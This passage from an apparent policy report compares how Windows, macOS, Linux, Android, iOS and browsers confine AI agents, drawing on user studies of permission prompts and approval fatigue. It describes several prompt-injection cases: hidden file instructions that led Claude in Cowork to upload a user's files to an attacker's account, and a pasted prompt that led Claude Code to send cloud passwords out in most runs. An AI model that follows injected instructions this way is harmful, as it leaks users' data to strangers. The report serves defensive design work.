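Companies can go further through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing staff devices. Microsoft (2026) announced on November 17 that Intune was rolling out policies that let administrators limit the files and network connections of supported agents. Administrators can also list unapproved agents, and a Windows machine that runs one can then lose access to company data until its user removes the agent. Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, notes that these controls are still in preview. The setup screen for blocking unapproved agents identifies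 them by the product codes in their Windows installers. This should work for well-known commercial agents, but it would miss one copied onto the machine as a folder of scripts, so Microsoft hasn't solved the problem of recognising an agent either.

### macOS: good parts, none made for agents

Apple has offered strong confinement on Macs for longer than Microsoft has offered AppContainer. The App Sandbox, introduced in 2011, keeps a program out of the user's files unless the user picks them in an "open" window or the developer has declared the access in advance. Apple has required it for everything in the Mac App Store since 2012. It is optional for programs from elsewhere, which generally include the agents that developers install from a command line.

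The sandbox also fits agents badly. A developer declares an app's permissions when building it, so they can't change with each request. The permission for outgoing connections covers the whole internet, so it can't restrict an agent to specific addresses. Any program that a sandboxed app starts inherits the app's limits, which tends to break the compilers and other tools that a coding agent needs.

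A second layer applies to all Mac programs, including those outside the store. macOS asks the user for consent when a program first tries to open the Documents, Desktop or Downloads folder, read contacts, use the microphone or record the screen. This gives some protection by default, which Windows mostly doesn't. But consent for a folder covers everything in it, for both reading and deleting. macOS also usually attributes a command-line agent's requests to the terminal, the window where the user typed the command to start it. If a developer once gave the terminal access to the whole disk to get a backup script working, every agent started from that terminal has that access too.

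To set limits for a single task, agent makers use sandbox-exec, an older command that applies a written profile to any program. Developers call the underlying mechanism Seatbelt. The profile can name folders and is easy to generate for each task. Apple has marked the command as deprecated for years, meaning that developers should stop relying on it, and has never properly documented the profile language. Claude Code, Codex and MXC all depend on the command on the Mac. Apple could remove it in any release, although doing so would break many products.

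Apple gives firmer support to virtual machines, the strongest boundary on a Mac. Its Virtualization framework lets any developer run a complete second operating system, and in 2025 Apple released open-source tools that run each Linux container in its own small virtual machine. These tools are general-purpose, so the agent maker still has to decide which folders to share, how to filter network traffic and where to keep passwords.

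### Linux: a kernel with everything and a common interface for none of it

Sandlock, the tool by Wang and Zheng discussed above, showed that the Linux kernel can enforce a detailed policy with little overhead. The kernel has three main controls for this. Landlock, added in 2021, lets a program without administrator rights irreversibly limit itself and everything it starts to a list of folders. Seccomp filters the requests that a program may make to the kernel. Namespaces give a program its own view of files, other programs and the network. An agent's maker, or a tool acting for the maker, must switch on Landlock and seccomp. An ordinary program started from a Linux terminal has its user's rights, as on Windows.

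Linux also has no single vendor to decide how its controls are combined. The kernel project supplies the controls, and the distributions (the projects and companies that assemble complete Linux systems) decide which to enable. Ubuntu, for example, restricts the namespaces that ordinary programs can create, because attackers had used them to reach flaws in the kernel. A sandbox that works on one distribution can therefore fail on another until an administrator changes a setting.

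OpenShell, an open-source program for running agents under the three kernel controls, is the most serious attempt at a common layer. Its backers include NVIDIA, Red Hat, Docker, GitHub, Google, SAP and Dell. In 2026 Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution and related software to companies, included OpenShell as a developer preview in OpenShift AI. That platform runs AI on a company's servers, so the preview does not bring OpenShell to people who run Linux on a laptop.

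Every OpenShell sandbox starts with no outbound network access. A central IT department sets a minimum policy that individual teams can extend but not weaken. Like Sandlock, OpenShell can filter web requests by type. In Red Hat's worked example, the sandbox runs Claude Code with a dummy key for Anthropic's service, so the agent has no access to the real one.

OpenShell also addresses the problem of writing policies in advance. When it refuses a connection, it returns a message that specifies the missing rule, and the agent can propose adding it. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal, and can give a reason so that the agent asks for less next time. A company can also let OpenShell automatically approve changes that seem low-risk if the rule passes four formal checks. Three of these concern connections that carry credentials, and the fourth concerns certain internal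 network addresses. The checks ignore the agent's explanation for the rule, which is sensible because the explanation may come from a hidden line in an invoice. But as Red Hat describes the checks, a rule for an unfamiliar address that needs no credentials might pass all four, which would let a hijacked agent send a client list to a stranger. A company that worries about leaks should probably have a person approve new addresses.

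Flaws in the shared kernel can let an agent bypass the kernel's controls, so Red Hat's claim that an agent cannot do this is too strong. The claim is much closer to the truth for an agent that is merely following an injected instruction.

### Android and iOS: confined from the start

If the accountant instead installs an agent from an app store on a phone, the agent can't open the mail app's database or the banking app's files, even if it follows a hidden instruction to do so. Since 2008, Android has given each app its own user identity in the underlying Linux system, and iOS has put each app in a sandbox with its own storage. The agent also needs the user's permission to access contacts, photographs and location. Both systems impose these limits automatically, and the agent's maker can't opt out.

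Of the five systems, Android comes closest to having a public standard with a test. Google publishes the requirements a phone must meet to count as compatible, including separation between apps, and a test suite that manufacturers run on their devices. The suite tests whether apps are separate from each other, but not whether an agent stays within the limits of one task.

A phone's sandbox separates apps, but an agent is useful mainly when it works across them, so Apple and Google have built interfaces that let assistants act in other apps. Apple's App Intents, introduced in 2022, lets developers declare actions, such as sending a message or adding an event, that Siri or the Shortcuts app can run. Google's AppFunctions, introduced with Android 16 in 2025, does something similar for assistants such as Gemini. At first, Google let only privileged apps, which generally come with the phone, call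 these functions, so makers of rival agents had reason to complain of favouritism.

These actions cross the sandbox by design. If a hidden instruction in an invoice leads the accountant's assistant to send a message through the mail app, the mail app sends it with its own rights. The sandbox doesn't block this because no app has opened another's files. The harm is limited to the actions that developers have declared, and by any confirmation step in the app or the system. These limits leave the assistant with less access than a laptop user's full rights, but they aren't a confinement policy for the job.

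On Android, an agent could operate nearly everything on the phone through accessibility services, which exist to help people with disabilities. An app that receives this permission can read what other apps display and press their buttons. iOS gives ordinary apps no equivalent. An agent on an iPhone that needs to use another company's service usually has to log in to it directly over the internet, where the phone's protections no longer apply.

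### What agent makers build on top

Most makers of laptop agents have not waited for a common standard. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes with unusual frankness what containing Claude involves and where it went wrong. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, praised it because sandbox makers rarely document their products well enough for anyone to judge how far to trust them.

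Claude Code at first asked users to approve each risky step, and within weeks they were approving steps almost without reading them. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can read files, write only in its working folder and use the network only if somebody allows it. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS, and on Linux it uses bubblewrap, a tool built on namespaces. A process outside the sandbox controls whether each command runs inside it, so an injected instruction or a careless click can still make a command run unconfined.

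Anthropic made a different choice for Cowork, an agent for office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell commands. Cowork runs the code that Claude writes in a virtual machine, using Apple's Virtualization framework on a Mac and a Windows service called HCS on a PC. The virtual machine can access only the folders that the user connects, and passwords stay in the host's store. Originally the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic then moved the part that talks to the model outside and left the generated code inside, which it considers a small loss of security.

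One of Cowork's failures is directly relevant to what a vendor could take over. Its network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher tested it with a file containing hidden instructions and a key to a different Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The filter allowed the upload because the address was on its list. Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy inside the virtual machine, which accepts only requests that carry the key issued to that session.

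Anthropic's engineers concluded that the parts they had written themselves were the weakest. The virtual machine software and the kernel filters held, while the custom proxy failed. This is fairly good evidence for having vendors supply more of the boundary, because a part that many companies use gets more scrutiny than one that a single company wrote for itself. It is weaker evidence for a vendor-supplied network filter, because a proxy from Microsoft or Apple could not have distinguished one Anthropic key from another unless Anthropic had specified what to look for.

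In another test, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud passwords and send it to an outside address. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, the model had no basis for flagging them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have helped.

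OpenAI's Codex follows a similar pattern. It offers a read-only mode, a mode that can write in the working folder with the network off by default, and a full-access mode that OpenAI labels dangerous. To implement these modes, it uses Seatbelt on the Mac, kernel controls on Linux and, on Windows, a sandbox that OpenAI had to build itself. Millward lists Codex among the agents that now support MXC, but dsebastien could not confirm from the project's code or documentation that Codex uses it.

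MXC is meant to spare agent makers this repeated work. It runs on Windows, macOS and Linux, but a single policy doesn't produce the same protection on all three. If a maker wants an agent to reach only the model developer and one mail provider, MXC rejects the list of permitted addresses on a Mac, because Seatbelt has no rule for them. MXC's documentation tells the maker to put the list in a proxy instead. Anthropic's own sandbox also uses Seatbelt on the Mac, yet it supports such a list. So MXC currently offers less on a Mac than a determined agent maker can build alone. One developer in the Hacker News discussion asked why everybody was shipping a separate sandbox instead of agreeing on a common policy model. Another replied that MXC has to work on several systems, which OpenShell doesn't.

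### How far each vendor already meets a duty

No desktop vendor meets a duty to default or a duty to enforce for agents in general. Microsoft comes close to meeting a duty to provide. Windows 11 has a documented interface that rival agents already use. However, its stronger boundaries are unfinished, it is unclear whether the Home edition is covered, and outsiders have no agreed public test for checking whether a container meets a stated guarantee. A company's administrator can use Intune to impose something like a default on supported agents.

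macOS has no standard confinement for agents, so Apple would meet a duty to provide it only if general-purpose components counted. Apple has told developers to stop using the tool that suits agents best, though it does enforce the App Sandbox on apps it sells through the Mac App Store. The Linux kernel project provides all the necessary controls but no common interface to them. Red Hat's preview of OpenShell is a start on such an interface for company servers.

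On phones, Google and Apple already enforce a boundary around every app, including agents, so they would already meet a duty to enforce that boundary. Neither yet confines an agent to the task its user has given it, so a duty to do that would be new to both.

| System | Mechanism | On by default | Open to rival agents | Published guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Agent account and workspace (2025 preview) | No, an administrator turns it on | Private preview planned for other developers | Microsoft promised to defend the boundary under its security criteria |
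| Windows 11 | MXC | No, the agent's maker, user or administrator has to ask | Yes, and the code is open source | Stable interface for version 1, but no agreed test of the boundary |
| macOS | App Sandbox | Only for Mac App Store apps | Yes | Apple documents the limits and fixes escapes |
| macOS | Consent prompts for some folders and devices | Yes | Yes | Apple documents them, but they cover whole folders |
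| macOS | Seatbelt profiles | No | Yes, through a deprecated command | None for agent makers |
| macOS | Virtual machines | No | Yes | Documented framework, with the policy left to the agent maker |
| Linux | Landlock, seccomp and namespaces | No for ordinary programs | Yes | Kernel documentation, with settings that vary by distribution |
| Linux servers | OpenShell in Red Hat's OpenShift AI | No, but each sandbox starts without outbound access | Yes | Developer preview only |
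| Android | App sandbox | Yes, for every installed app | Yes, though Google initially reserved calls to other apps' functions | Written requirements and a public test suite for phone makers |
| iOS | App sandbox | Yes, for every installed app | Yes, though declared actions run through Siri and Shortcuts | Apple documents the limits and fixes escapes |

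## What permission systems on phones achieved

Phones are the clearest case of platform owners confining all third-party apps. A sandbox automatically separates each app from other apps and from most of the system. Permissions are exceptions that the user can grant, such as letting an app read contacts or use the microphone. The sandbox has probably done more than permissions to protect users, though they see only the permissions.

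### The sandbox

Android gives each app its own Linux user identity, so a torch app can't read a mail app's messages, just as a student can't open a professor's files on a university machine. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, this applies to every app, whatever language it is written in, because the kernel enforces it. An app generally has to exploit a flaw in the kernel to escape the sandbox.

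Google has tightened the sandbox several times. In early versions, an app could make its own files readable by every other app, and careless developers leaked data this way. Android 8 limited which requests apps could make to the kernel, Android 9 stopped apps from opening their files to everyone, and Android 10 removed direct access to shared folders such as the camera's. Users did not have to make any decisions for these protections to work. Some of the changes applied only to apps built for the newer version, which gave developers time to adapt but left older apps under the older rules.

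Google's compatibility rules stop phone makers from leaving out or weakening the sandbox. In the Android 9 rules, *9.2. UID and Process Isolation* requires the sandbox on every device, and *9.7. Kernel Security Features* forbids manufacturers to let users or app developers reconfigure the protections at the lowest levels of the system. Google thus makes enforcing the sandbox a duty for manufacturers that use Android.

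*The Android Platform Security Model* (2019), a paper by Android's engineers, explains the benefit of never giving an app its user's full rights. On a desktop, ransomware (a program that scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them) runs with its victim's rights, so it can rewrite whatever the victim can without breaking any rule. An Android app can get another app's data only if the user, the developers of both apps and the system all agree, so tricking the user isn't enough. As a result, users lose some power over their own phones. For example, they can't copy a messaging app's history into a backup program unless the messaging app's developer has provided a way.

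*Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) gives a rough indication of the result. It cites a security report which found that, in 2018, 0.08% of devices that got apps only from Google's store had potentially harmful apps. That is still 800,000 devices in every billion, and the store's own screening deserves part of the credit for the low rate. But a harmful app inside the sandbox can also do much less damage than ransomware on a laptop.

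### From one question at installation to many during use

Until 2015, users installing an Android app saw a list of the sensitive permissions it requested and had to accept them all or go without the app. As *Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps* (2021) describes, the only way to revoke a permission was to uninstall the app. Android 6 made apps request permissions while running, usually when they first needed them. The user could refuse one request, keep the app and change the decision later. Apps built for earlier versions still got every permission they requested at installation, but users could now revoke them.

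The iPhone never had such a list. From 2008 an app had to ask before using the phone's location, but it could read the whole address book without asking. In February 2012 a programmer noticed that Path, a social network, was copying its users' contacts to its own servers. Later that year, iOS 6 began requiring apps to ask before opening contacts, calendars or photographs. Since then both systems have added options between allowing and refusing access.

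| Year | Android | iOS |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | Location only while the app is in use |
| 2015 | Requests during use, which the user can refuse one at a time | |
| 2019 | Location only while the app is in use | Location for one occasion |
| 2020 | Location, camera and microphone for one occasion; automatic removal of permissions from unused apps | Chosen photographs instead of the whole library; approximate location |
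| 2021 | Approximate location | |
| 2023 | Chosen photographs instead of the whole library | |
| 2024 | | Chosen contacts instead of the whole address book |

Two of the ideas behind these changes need almost no attention from the user. Android automatically withdraws an app's sensitive permissions when the user hasn't opened it for a few months. With the second idea, the picker, the system shows the user's contacts, the user taps one, and the app receives only that one. No permission prompt appears, because choosing the contact grants access to it. Android's engineers prefer pickers to broad permissions wherever possible, and one of their rules is that the operating system "must not offload a difficult problem onto the user".

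### What people did with the questions

Google's engineers stopped listing permissions at installation because they had concluded that users weren't equipped to make the decision at that point. The best-known evidence comes from a 2012 paper by Felt, Ha and colleagues. *Android Permissions* reports an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 more as they installed apps. In both groups, about 17% paid attention to permissions during installation. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. A minority did notice and understand the warnings, and other users may benefit if that minority complains in public reviews.

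Even a user who read the list could not tell from it when an app would use its permissions. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android that recorded each time an app used a protected resource. They collected 27 million records in a week, and in about three quarters of them the app was not visible to the user. At least 80% of the participants wanted to prevent at least one of these uses, and together they wanted to block more than a third. But there was more than one use a second for each person, so the phones could not have prompted users about every one.

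People have more context for judging a permission request when it appears while they are using the app. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days. Users were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they hadn't expected, which suggests that many of them were exercising some judgement. But when an app explained its request, the refusal rate roughly halved. A dishonest developer can easily add an explanation, and an AI agent can write a persuasive one for every request.

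Developers also asked for more permissions than their apps needed. In 2011 Felt and other colleagues checked 940 Android apps and found that about a third requested permissions they never used. Solanki and colleagues still treat this as a problem in their review of research up to 2022. An unused permission does no harm by itself, but anyone who takes control of the app gets it too.

Refusing a permission also did not always protect the data it covered. An app that couldn't use the phone's location but could open its photographs could read the coordinates that the camera had stored in them. An app with permission to read the phone's identifying number could write it into shared storage, where an app without that permission could find it. Joel Reardon and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had found both practices in a search of about 88,000 apps. The second method is one of the escape routes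 Lampson described in 1973. Better questions to the user would not have helped, since these users had already refused permission. Google instead changed the system itself, hiding the coordinates from apps without a further permission and restricting the shared storage.

### Why laptops did not follow

Apple's App Sandbox and Microsoft's AppContainer arrived a few years after the phone sandboxes. Each company tied its sandbox to a new app store, and much of the software people relied on stayed outside those stores.

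On the Mac, the makers of professional tools had the most trouble with Apple's sandbox. A web developer's editor has to open files all over the disk, start other programs and connect to servers, and the sandbox restricted all of these. Panic moved its web editor, Coda, out of the Mac App Store in 2014, and Bare Bones Software did the same with its text editor, BBEdit, which returned in 2019 after Apple had loosened the sandbox's restrictions. Both companies could leave the store because Mac users can install programs from anywhere.

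Microsoft went further with Windows RT, a 2012 version of Windows for tablets. Apart from Microsoft's own programs, such as Office, it ran only sandboxed apps from the store. Existing Windows programs didn't work on it, and in 2013 the company wrote off $900 million, largely on unsold tablets. A different type of processor and a shortage of apps contributed to the failure, so the sandbox alone can't be blamed. In 2016 Microsoft began letting developers put ordinary desktop programs that ran with the user's full rights in the store, so being in the store no longer meant that Windows confined a program.

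Phones avoided these problems mainly because they had no older programs to keep working. When the first iPhone went on sale in 2007, no outside developer had an app for it, so there were none for a sandbox to break. Windows users, by contrast, had decades of programs whose developers had assumed that the software could open any of the user's files.

Android is evidence that confining apps doesn't depend on controlling the app store, though people often give that control as the other explanation. Android users can install apps from outside Google's store, and those apps run in the same sandbox because the kernel enforces it. The store adds a way for the vendor to inspect and remove apps.

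If old software was the main obstacle, agents are better candidates for confinement than desktop programs were in 2012, because most are only a year or two old and their makers update them constantly. But coding agents also run the old programs, including compilers and build tools, inside the same boundary. It is encouraging that Wang and Zheng successfully ran common build tools under Sandlock.

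### Agents and approval fatigue

Many laptop agents first adopted only the weaker half of the phone model, using prompts without a sandbox. People who see too many prompts stop reading them, which engineers call approval fatigue. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve most of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, so they were still exercising some judgement.

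Anthropic also ran an experiment to test whether users approve commands out of carelessness or because the commands are harmless. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that used a model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

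Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default. The testers also had less to lose than real developers, because they weren't working on their own projects. But even if real developers were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands. The automated check can't replace confinement either, because it relies on a model's judgement of each action and let through about one dangerous command in nine.

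Many users switch off permission prompts before they tire of them. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with the prompts off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the program to stop prompting them about shell commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. People tend to overstate how careful they are in such answers, so their actual behaviour is probably worse.

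Even reading a prompt carefully may not be enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and the users' own review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A phone's microphone prompt names what the app would access, whereas approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever the script contains.

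Similar habits appear when people review an agent's finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. The increase in approvals followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which suggests it was not simply a justified response to better agents. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell.

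A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that with Claude Code's sandbox, the user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to go outside the boundary. Anthropic says this cut prompts by 84%, so someone who used to see 50 in a session would see about 8. The testers paid less attention as prompts piled up, so people would probably read those 8 more carefully, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more willing to grant a request in an isolated environment, which is reasonable only if the isolation works.

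### Needs that nobody can list in advance

A phone app's developer can list the permissions the app might request before anyone installs it. But the permissions an agent needs change with each task its user gives it, and again as the agent reads files and discovers what the task involves.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither of Android's methods, granting permissions at installation or requesting them during use, suits AI agents. A list at installation would have to cover everything the agent might be asked to do, so it would permit nearly everything. Requests during use work on phones because an app needs only a handful of protected resources, whereas an agent may have to request several pieces of personal data to book one flight.

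Users also find it hard to judge what data an agent needs. Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant, and asked each of them 20 questions about sharing data with it. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't require, and participants were warned to watch for this. Nobody got every decision right, and participants shared too much far more often than too little. When the assistant presented unneeded data as necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. The researchers then trained a model to predict each person's decisions, and it was right 85.1% of the time. An error rate of about 15% is poor for deciding who receives a client list, though it might be acceptable for choosing music.

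Yan (2026) tested whether people do better by setting general rules when they have time to think, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model handled some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

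The group with rules did worst, stopping about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on every action and 54% for the group with the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had explicitly approved 133. All three groups felt about equally in control.

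Yan added some participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, and the gap between that group and the one with the model may be due to chance. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake. Still, the study's results make it seem unlikely that a settings page full of rules would protect the accountant. They also suggest that wording matters. People who decided on each action from a plain description stopped 60% of the unwanted ones. They did far better than Anthropic's testers did with shell commands, although the tasks were too different for a strict comparison.

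### What carries over to agents

The sandbox is the part of the phone model worth copying. It protects people who don't read permission prompts, and a vendor can build it without knowing what each agent will do. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the office workers who use Cowork, and recommends that administrators give them an always-on boundary. But phone sandboxes separate one app from another, and an agent that handles many jobs also needs separation between jobs.

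Phone permissions carry over much less well to AI agents. If a law required the operating system to ask before each risky action, vendors could comply by adding prompts that most people would approve without reading. The prompts would also give agent makers an excuse for any harm, since the user would have agreed to each risky action.

Pickers and expiring grants are more promising, because the user grants access by doing something they would do anyway. Suppose the accountant drags the folder of invoices into OpenClaw's window. Windows could treat this as permission to read only that folder, and withdraw it when the job ends. Nobody would have to predict what the agent will need, and by the afternoon the agent could no longer read the payroll files from the morning's job.

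Someone still has to handle needs that emerge halfway through a job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. If the agent finds that an invoice is missing and wants to look in another folder, the system can open the picker again, and the accountant will probably understand the request. If it wants to connect to an unfamiliar web address, the accountant has no familiar object to pick and must again approve something that only a specialist could judge. A company's administrator can decide such cases, but a self-employed accountant would depend on the default that the vendor or the agent maker had chosen.

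## How browser makers agreed on confinement without a law

Apple and Google each designed a phone sandbox alone and imposed it on their app developers. Browser makers couldn't do this, because anyone can publish a website and people expect it to open in every browser, including those made by rival companies. When the accountant opens a news page, the browser downloads programs from the newspaper and perhaps a dozen advertising firms, and runs them without asking. This is mostly safe because the rival browser makers came to share a rule about what such programs may read, without any law requiring it.

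### The same-origin rule

Suppose the accountant has logged in to bank.com in one tab and opens attacker.com in another (example sites from *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026). A program on attacker.com requests the text of the bank's page. The browser compares the two pages' origins, each of which combines a protocol (such as HTTPS), a host name (such as bank.com) and a port number. The host names differ, so the browser blocks the request.

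The attacker could instead load the bank's page in a frame inside attacker.com. The accountant would then see both pages at once, but the program in the outer page still couldn't read the inner one. A program from bank.com could read it because the origins match. The browser compares origins without checking which site is dishonest.

The rule is better at stopping one site from reading another's data than at stopping unwanted actions. A program on attacker.com can make the browser send a request to bank.com. For years browsers attached the accountant's bank cookie to such requests, so a hidden form could order a transfer in the accountant's name. This made the browser a confused deputy, and banks had to add their own checks.

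Netscape introduced the rule in 1995, along with JavaScript, the programming language used in web pages. Rival browser makers copied it because sites written for Netscape's browser had to work in theirs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, did not publish a common definition of an origin until 2011, in *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011). In a draft of that standard, Barth wrote that the security model had "evolved largely organically".

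Part of the rule still had no formal specification. Schwenk, Niemietz and Mainka (2017), in *Same-Origin Policy*, ran 544 tests on each of ten browsers to see how a page and a document embedded in it could interact. The browsers behaved differently in about 23% of the tests, which the researchers blame on the missing specification. Browser makers thus agreed voluntarily on the central case early, but their browsers still handled edge cases inconsistently more than twenty years later.

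### The sandboxes beneath the rule

In 2008 most browsers ran as a single program with the user's full rights, so a flaw in the image decoder could give an attacker the user's files. Google assumed such flaws would keep turning up. The Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) calls perfect code "almost impossible to achieve" in a project the size of a browser.

Google therefore divided Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, into two parts. The rendering engine reads web pages and runs their programs in a sandbox that keeps the engine away from the user's files. The browser kernel, which is separate from the operating system's kernel, stores passwords and handles disk and network access. When the browser kernel downloads a site's icon, it passes the picture to the rendering engine for decoding, in case the picture contains an attack.

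*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) checks this design against a year of disclosed flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run any code, 38 (70.4%) would have been in the sandboxed part. Chromium's own designers did this analysis on paper and assumed that the sandbox holds. They also left a large gap by letting plug-ins such as Flash run outside the sandbox with the user's full rights, because existing sites and plug-ins depended on that.

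The 2008 sandbox protected the computer from malicious web pages, but an attacker who took over a rendering engine could still obtain the cookies for every site. In July 2018, Google launched Site Isolation, which restricts each rendering process to pages from a single site, and turned it on by default for all sites in desktop Chrome. The work had become urgent that January, when researchers disclosed Spectre. This attack exploits the design of processors to read memory within a process, so it works even if the browser has no flaws.

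Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, found 94 flaws from 2014 to 2018 that let one site read another's pages. Chrome's new design mitigates such flaws, though it doesn't protect some content, such as images. Chrome received two reports of such flaws in the six months after the launch, compared with nine in the six months before. The design increased memory use by 9–13% and the time before a page began to appear by at most 2.25%. Google needed almost 450,000 lines of code and introduced the change in stages, first for browser extensions and then for sites that companies' administrators had picked.

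Reis and colleagues also say the browser has to decide where the boundaries go, because it can tell which page belongs to which site. Keeping processes apart is a job for the operating system and the hardware, and it "cannot be left to applications to enforce". The same division suits AI agents, with agent makers deciding the boundaries and operating system vendors enforcing them.

### What the makers standardised and what each built alone

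Two bodies write most of the web's shared rules. Members of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) include companies, universities and other organisations. WHATWG, which people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded in 2004, maintains the standard for HTML, the language of web pages.

A proposal usually starts as a public draft that anyone can criticise. Other browser makers say whether they support it, and W3C's specialist groups review its effects on privacy, security and accessibility. W3C normally wants two independent implementations before it makes a specification a full standard. WHATWG wants support from the makers of at least two browser engines, along with tests. Browser makers share the tests in a public collection called web-platform-tests, so anyone can look up which browser fails which test.

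Neither body can force a company to adopt a standard. But if a browser maker ignores a standard that sites rely on, those sites break in its browser, and its users can install another one in a minute.

The browser makers standardised the behaviour that sites rely on, and each built the internals itself. A bank's web developer can count on other origins being unable to read the bank's page, and doesn't need to know how many processes each browser uses. gHacks' *Firefox's Project Fission* describes Mozilla following Google with its own version of Site Isolation, a project that needed work from nearly every Firefox engineering team. Mozilla began releasing it to desktop users in late 2021, more than three years after Google. In the meantime, the two browsers followed the same rule but gave unequal protection when an attack got past it.

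A standard for operating systems could use the same division. It could require that a confined agent be unable to open files outside its list of permitted files, and a public test could check this by trying to open one. Microsoft, Apple and the Linux projects could meet the requirement with AppContainer, Seatbelt and Landlock, or later with something better.

### Do Not Track

Browser makers also agreed on a rule, Do Not Track, that achieved almost nothing. With each request, the browser sent a short signal that the user did not want companies to track them from site to site. Firefox offered the signal in 2011, and the other major browsers followed by the end of 2012. A W3C group worked on the specification for more than seven years.

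Most sites and advertising companies ignored the Do Not Track signal. Those that obeyed it would have lost advertising income to those that didn't, and users couldn't check who was obeying. The parties couldn't agree on what counted as tracking. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, advertisers objected that it no longer expressed a choice by the user. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because so few sites had adopted the specification. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because the signal helped companies recognise a browser.

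A later signal, Global Privacy Control, has done better because the law backs it. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid California $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about ignoring the signal. From January 2027, California will also require browser makers to provide a setting that sends this kind of signal.

Browsers could enforce the same-origin rule themselves, and only a few browser makers had to agree on it. Do Not Track was a request that browsers could send but not enforce, so it depended on the cooperation of a vast number of sites and advertisers that stood to lose money. Some proposals for agents could likewise be enforced by a few vendors in their own software, while others would need many outside parties to cooperate.

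| Rule | Who has to apply it | What happens if the other party ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Same-origin rule | The browser | The browser refuses access |
| Do Not Track | The site that receives the signal | The site goes on tracking, and the user can't tell |
| Limits on an agent's files and connections | The operating system | The system refuses access |
| A maker's declaration that its program is an agent | The agent maker | The agent runs as an ordinary program |
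| A site's label on text that an agent shouldn't trust | The agent | The agent reads the text and may follow it |

File and network limits are enforceable because the operating system can impose them without the agent's cooperation. They would also need few implementers, namely Microsoft, Apple, Google and the main Linux projects. There are far more agent makers, but the limits hold without their consent.

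Operating system vendors have weaker incentives to agree on confinement than browser makers had. No browser maker gained much by letting attacker.com read bank.com. But an agent with access to everything is more useful than a confined one until something goes wrong, and the big operating system vendors sell agents themselves. Customers also exert less pressure, because switching from Windows to macOS means buying a new computer. Agent makers who support several systems would benefit from common rules, much as web developers did, and large companies that buy laptops can ask for them. It is hard to say whether that is enough pressure, but the web's history is discouraging, since sixteen years passed between Netscape's rule and the common definition of an origin.

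### When the agent is inside the browser

Agents have already weakened the rule that browser makers agreed on. A browser's agent often needs several sites for one job, so the browser's maker may let it read across origins. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how an agent's tools carry data between zones that the browser should keep apart.

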